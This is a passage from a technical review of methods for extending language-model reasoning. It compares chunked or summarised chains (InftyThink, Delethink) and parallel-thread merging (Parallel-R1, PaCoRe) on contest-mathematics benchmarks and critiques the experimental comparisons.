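The largest gains came on harder problems, and the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 32.9 to 44.0 per cent on AIME 2024. Larger models gained less, and the two largest scored slightly lower on MATH500 with summaries than without them. The models that summarised also wrote 4 to 21 per cent more tokens, so the comparison isn't quite at equal length. It also provides little evidence about very long runs, because an average answer of 5,000 to 8,000 tokens fits into two pieces and many runs were cut only once or not at all.

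Yan and colleagues also varied the length of the pieces. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 38.3 per cent with pieces of 2,000 tokens, 44.0 with 4,000 and 39.3 with 6,000. Longer pieces did better in the first few cycles, but the advantage later shrank and sometimes reversed. The team suggests that a long piece can commit the model to an approach that is hard to revise later.

### Carrying over the last 4,000 tokens

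Aghajohari and colleagues dropped the summary altogether. Their method, Delethink, works as follows:

1. The model reasons for up to 8,000 tokens.
2. The software deletes everything except the last 4,000 tokens and the first hundred or so tokens of the run, which may contain a plan.
3. The model reads the problem and the surviving text, and writes up to 4,000 new tokens.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, for at most five chunks in all, or 8,000 + 4 × 4,000 = 24,000 tokens.

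The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way on about 40,000 contest-level problems. A run earned one point for a correct answer within the limit and nothing otherwise. The team did not tell the model to write summaries, but a run succeeds only if the model can continue each new chunk from the text that was kept. Training therefore favours models that end a chunk by restating whatever they still need.

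For the baseline, the team gave the same model the same training with unbroken chains of up to 24,000 tokens. Delethink scored higher on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the 2025 Harvard–MIT tournament (HMMT), and matched or slightly beat the baseline on science and coding questions. A third model, trained on unbroken chains of at most 8,000 tokens, did 5.5 per cent worse than Delethink. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to separating the effect of depth from that of an unbroken context. The extra 16,000 tokens of depth clearly helped, and seeing all 24,000 tokens at once gave no further benefit.

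The unbroken-chain model stopped improving beyond 24,000 tokens, while Delethink continued to improve up to 128,000 and solved some AIME 2025 problems only after as many as 140,000. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the unbroken chains grew longer than any the model was trained on, whereas Delethink's chunks stayed the same size as in training. A fairer comparison would include a model trained on unbroken chains of 128,000 tokens, which the team did not build.

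The reason is computation. In an ordinary transformer, each new token attends to all earlier ones, so computation grows with the square of the chain's length. Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training a model to think for 94,000 tokens on average would take 27 months on one Nvidia H100 chip with unbroken chains, and 7 months with Delethink. At a million tokens, the chunked method needs about one seventeenth as much computation. Two runs with the same number of tokens can therefore need very different amounts of computation, which complicates any comparison "at equal tokens".

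Larger models can work across cuts without special training. The team tested the method on GPT-OSS, an open OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters, and on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. Both models kept nearly all of their ordinary accuracy with chunks of 16,000 tokens but did worse with chunks of 8,000. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-OSS solved 161 questions with cuts and 159 without. As with InftyThink, cutting neither hurt nor helped stronger models much.

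In a further run, the team raised the limit to 23 chunks, or 96,000 tokens, and trained for only 150 more steps. The model then solved 49 per cent of AIME 2024 with solutions averaging 36,000 tokens. The longest budget they tried was 256,000 tokens, which requires 62 cuts. A 4.5-hour session at 50 tokens a second, or 810,000 tokens, would require about 200 cuts.

### What a summary loses or keeps by mistake

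A detail that later steps need has to survive every summary. If each new summary replaces the last and keeps the detail with probability 0.9, a figure chosen only for illustration, the detail has a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten summaries and about a 3 per cent chance of surviving 32.

In the multiplication experiment, only 51.8 per cent of the untrained summariser's summaries listed the finished problems. In one run, the summary described the multiplication in progress as if it were the whole task, and the model solved that multiplication and stopped. After training, 90.0 per cent of summaries listed the finished problems.

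Yan and colleagues tested whether training is necessary. They cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning every 4,000 tokens, had a summariser condense the text, and prompted the model to continue.

| Method | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken chain | 85.5% | 24.8% | 34.7% |
| Trained to summarise | 88.1% | 29.4% | 35.5% |
| Prompted, the model summarises itself | 83.6% | 26.9% | 26.8% |
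| Prompted, small separate summariser | 83.0% | 20.5% | 30.9% |
| Prompted, summariser with 70 billion parameters | 84.1% | 26.7% | 31.9% |

Prompted summaries lowered accuracy on two of the three sets, by up to eight points, and a summariser almost 50 times the size of the small one didn't fix this. Yan and colleagues attribute the losses to the model's lack of practice in working this way, which can make it lose information between cycles. On AIME 2024, though, two of the three prompted versions beat the unbroken chain. Summarising and restarting can both help and harm the same run, and the net effect depends on how much the length of the unbroken chain was hurting its accuracy.

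Some tasks require a model to remember more than a short text can hold. To find such a task, Aghajohari and colleagues tested crosswords, where deleting old reasoning can delete words the model has already found. On 7 × 7 puzzles, Delethink did about as well as unbroken chains. On 14 × 14 puzzles, both larger models did worse with Delethink. A long proof with many partial results to keep in view may be more like the larger crossword than like an AIME problem, whose answer is a single number.

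Cao and Xie's remedy is to reward the summariser for preserving whatever the solver would have done next:

1. The solver reasons for 4,096 tokens, and the software samples several continuations.
2. The summariser condenses all but the last 128 tokens.
3. The software measures how probable the same continuations are when the solver has only the summary and those 128 tokens.
4. The smaller the drop in probability, the higher the reward.

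On its own, this rule favours copying the end of the text, which predicts the next few words very well. Cao and Xie therefore put the most weight on words that are easier to predict from the full reasoning than from its last stretch alone. The solver never changes, and the training needs no correct answers. With 32,000 tokens for the solver, the method beat unbroken reasoning in all nine of their tests on contest mathematics and puzzles, by up to 7.7 points, and beat untrained summaries by up to 12 points. With 128,000 tokens, it beat unbroken reasoning by 10 points on the 90 problems of AIME 2024 to 2026. These budgets exclude the summariser, which writes at most 512 tokens after every 4,000 or so, adding up to about an eighth more text.

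The software can also keep every summary instead of replacing the old one. Each detail is then compressed only once, but the context grows. Over 128,000 tokens, 32 summaries of 512 tokens add up to about 16,000 tokens.

Two more papers also train the model to summarise. *InftyThink+* (2026) produces its training summaries with a summariser that is given only the latest piece of reasoning and the previous summary, as the model will be when it runs. InftyThink's summariser was given all the earlier pieces, so a model trained on its summaries may learn to state things that its own input doesn't contain. *ReSum* (2026) rewards a model for condensing its own reasoning, and reports higher average scores than two standard forms of reinforcement learning.

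A summary can still pass on a mistake. Cao and Xie's reward measures how faithfully a summary preserves the solver's course, so if the solver's work relied on a false lemma by token 4,000, the highest-scoring summary would keep it. Their approach depends on the solver still being reliable at that length, which is plausible for a contest problem but less so for a research problem, where a convincing wrong idea can come in the first few minutes. Delethink has the same weakness, since the last 4,000 tokens contain whatever the model has concluded, true or not. The large generate-verify-revise systems use verifiers partly to catch such errors before they reach the next draft.

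### Threads that branch and rejoin one chain

A model can also open parallel threads partway through a chain and then continue the chain with their results. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel-R1*, trained a model to do this at points where it was uncertain:

1. The model reasons in one chain until it writes a marker that opens a parallel block.
2. The software pauses the chain and starts several threads, which cannot see one another.
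3. When all have finished, the model writes a summary that draws out the main insights and settles conflicts.
4. The chain resumes with the threads and the summary in its context, and can branch again later.

Teaching the format was difficult because people rarely write this way. The team prompted an existing model for examples, and the model produced valid ones for 83.7 per cent of about 7,500 school arithmetic problems but for none of about 17,900 hard ones. They therefore taught the format on the easy problems, then used reinforcement learning, first on those problems and then on harder mathematics. In the last stage, they alternated between rewarding correct answers and rewarding the use of parallel threads. Rewarding only correct answers could lead the model to stop using threads, and always rewarding threads could make it use them unnecessarily.

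The resulting model was 8.4 per cent more accurate than one that learned ordinary sequential reasoning directly on the hard problems. The largest improvement in the paper was 42.9 per cent on AIME 2025, which brought the score to 25.6 per cent. That implies a baseline of about 18 per cent, so the gain was roughly two problems out of 30. It came from using parallel thinking as a temporary phase in the middle of training, so it shows that branching can help a model learn, but is much weaker evidence that branching helps while the model is solving a problem. Early in training, the threads explored different solutions, and later they mostly checked an answer from several angles.

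Parason, a system by Zhang and colleagues, also branches inside a chain, but it starts from existing long chains. The researchers convert these into a strict format that marks each branch as a subtask or a trial, then train the model with rewards for correct answers, for keeping the longest path short and for using both kinds of branch. They report that, under a tight limit on the longest path, Parason matches the results of an 8,000-token limit with a quarter of that length.

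### Rounds of threads that pass on their conclusions

PaCoRe, by the Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua University, merges threads over whole rounds. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PaCoRe*, describe this procedure:

1. Several threads solve the problem independently, each with a full chain of thought and a final conclusion.
2. The software keeps the conclusions and discards the reasoning behind them.
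3. In the next round, every thread reads the problem and all the conclusions, and then writes its own solution.
4. After the planned number of rounds, a single thread reads the last set of conclusions and gives the answer.

Passing on full chains would be impossible at this scale because 32 threads of 48,000 tokens come to about 1.5 million tokens, more than 11 times the team's sequence limit of 131,072. In a smaller test where later threads read the full chains, accuracy fell as computation increased.

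The model has 8 billion parameters. During training, it saw 16 to 24 stored answers to each problem and was rewarded for giving a correct answer. For mathematics, Hu and colleagues first kept only problems on which one to eight of 24 stored answers were right. A model that copied the most common answer would usually fail on these.

They report the total tokens for each setting but not the longest dependent path, so the table estimates the path as the average thread length times the number of stages. The true path is somewhat longer, because each stage has to wait for its longest thread. The scores are for HMMT 2025.

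| Method | Threads in each stage | Total tokens | Longest path, estimated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, one chain | 1 | 48,000 | 48,000 | 75.4% |
| Starting model, majority vote | 4 | 193,000 | 48,000 | 82.3% |
| Starting model, majority vote | 16 | 773,000 | 48,000 | 85.9% |
| Starting model, majority vote | 256 | 12.4 million | 48,000 | 84.7% |
| PaCoRe, low | 4, then 1 | 243,000 | 97,000 | 88.1% |
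| PaCoRe, medium | 16, then 1 | 869,000 | 102,000 | 92.9% |
| PaCoRe, high | 32, then 4, then 1 | 1.8 million | 146,000 | 94.5% |

In PaCoRe, four threads and a fifth that reads their conclusions beat a vote among 256 chains, with about one fiftieth of the total work. The gain could come from the second stage, which only roughly doubles the longest path, from the model's training, which ran 700 rounds longer than the voting model's, or from both. The paper doesn't report how well the trained model does alone or in a vote, so the two effects can't be separated.

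Most of the improvement between PaCoRe's settings came from running more threads. Going from four threads to 16 added 4.8 points and left the estimated path almost unchanged. Doubling the number of threads in the first round and adding a stage brought another 1.6 points, although there was less room for improvement by then. The high setting slightly beat OpenAI's GPT-5, which scored 93.2 per cent, but GPT-5 used about 16,000 tokens per problem, less than 1 per cent of what the high setting used.

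Hu and colleagues also compared a single round of N threads with N rounds of one thread each, where each thread reads only the conclusion before it. The sequential version's longest path was many times longer, but the parallel version made much better use of its computation. The sequential runs were at a disadvantage because the model had trained on sets of at least 16 conclusions, and a single conclusion doesn't include the approaches that failed. The result is therefore evidence against reasoning in many steps that pass on only a short answer, but not against a long chain that keeps its reasoning.

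Sequential work did better in experiments with a similar method from Meta. *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle called Parallel-Distill-Refine. In each round, threads write drafts and the model condenses them into a short workspace of fixed size, and the next round starts from that workspace alone. With one thread per round and no workspace, the model repeatedly improves a single draft. This beat one long chain but took longer.

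For every run, Madaan and colleagues count both the total tokens across all calls and the tokens on the path to the accepted answer. Both counts include the text the model reads, so the path count is somewhat larger than serial depth as defined here. With the path count held equal, the parallel version beat the single long chain by 11 per cent on AIME 2024 and by 9 per cent on AIME 2025. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on the cycle added about 5 per cent more. Because the parallel version used more total tokens, these gains measure what width and merging add at a fixed path length.

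### Threads that agree on a wrong answer

Hu and colleagues' results show that voting fails when most threads make the same mistake. On HMMT 2025, voting accuracy was 85.9 per cent with 16 chains, 85.1 per cent with 64 and 84.7 per cent with 256. A vote among 256 chains nearly always returns the model's most common answer, so that answer must be wrong on roughly 15 per cent of the problems, and adding voters only makes the wrong result more certain. On Apex, a set of problems that the starting model alone never solved, the vote scored 0.3 per cent with four chains and zero with more, while PaCoRe's high setting reached 2.3 per cent.

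Merging can spread a shared mistake further, because every thread in the next round reads the same text. Madaan and colleagues found that current models anchor on earlier answers and also forget useful partial results. They call for a workspace that records contradictions and unsolved parts as well as points of agreement. In another version, each new thread gets its own random selection of previous drafts, so that a common error doesn't reach every thread.

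The opposite failure, which Hu and colleagues call "Reasoning Solipsism", is to ignore the other threads' conclusions and solve the problem from the beginning. Models without special training often do this, especially in programming and theorem proving, where answers are hard to compare quickly. On a coding test, their starting model gained almost nothing from extra rounds, so its second stage was in effect another independent attempt. After training, the model referred to the supplied answers far more often.

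They also measured how often the model found a correct solution after reading only wrong conclusions, and this rate rose during training. They take this as a sign that the model can rebuild a valid solution from flawed pieces. But a model that ignored the wrong conclusions and started afresh would also sometimes succeed, and would do so more often as training improved it. To tell the two apart, they would need to test the same model on the same problems without any conclusions to read.
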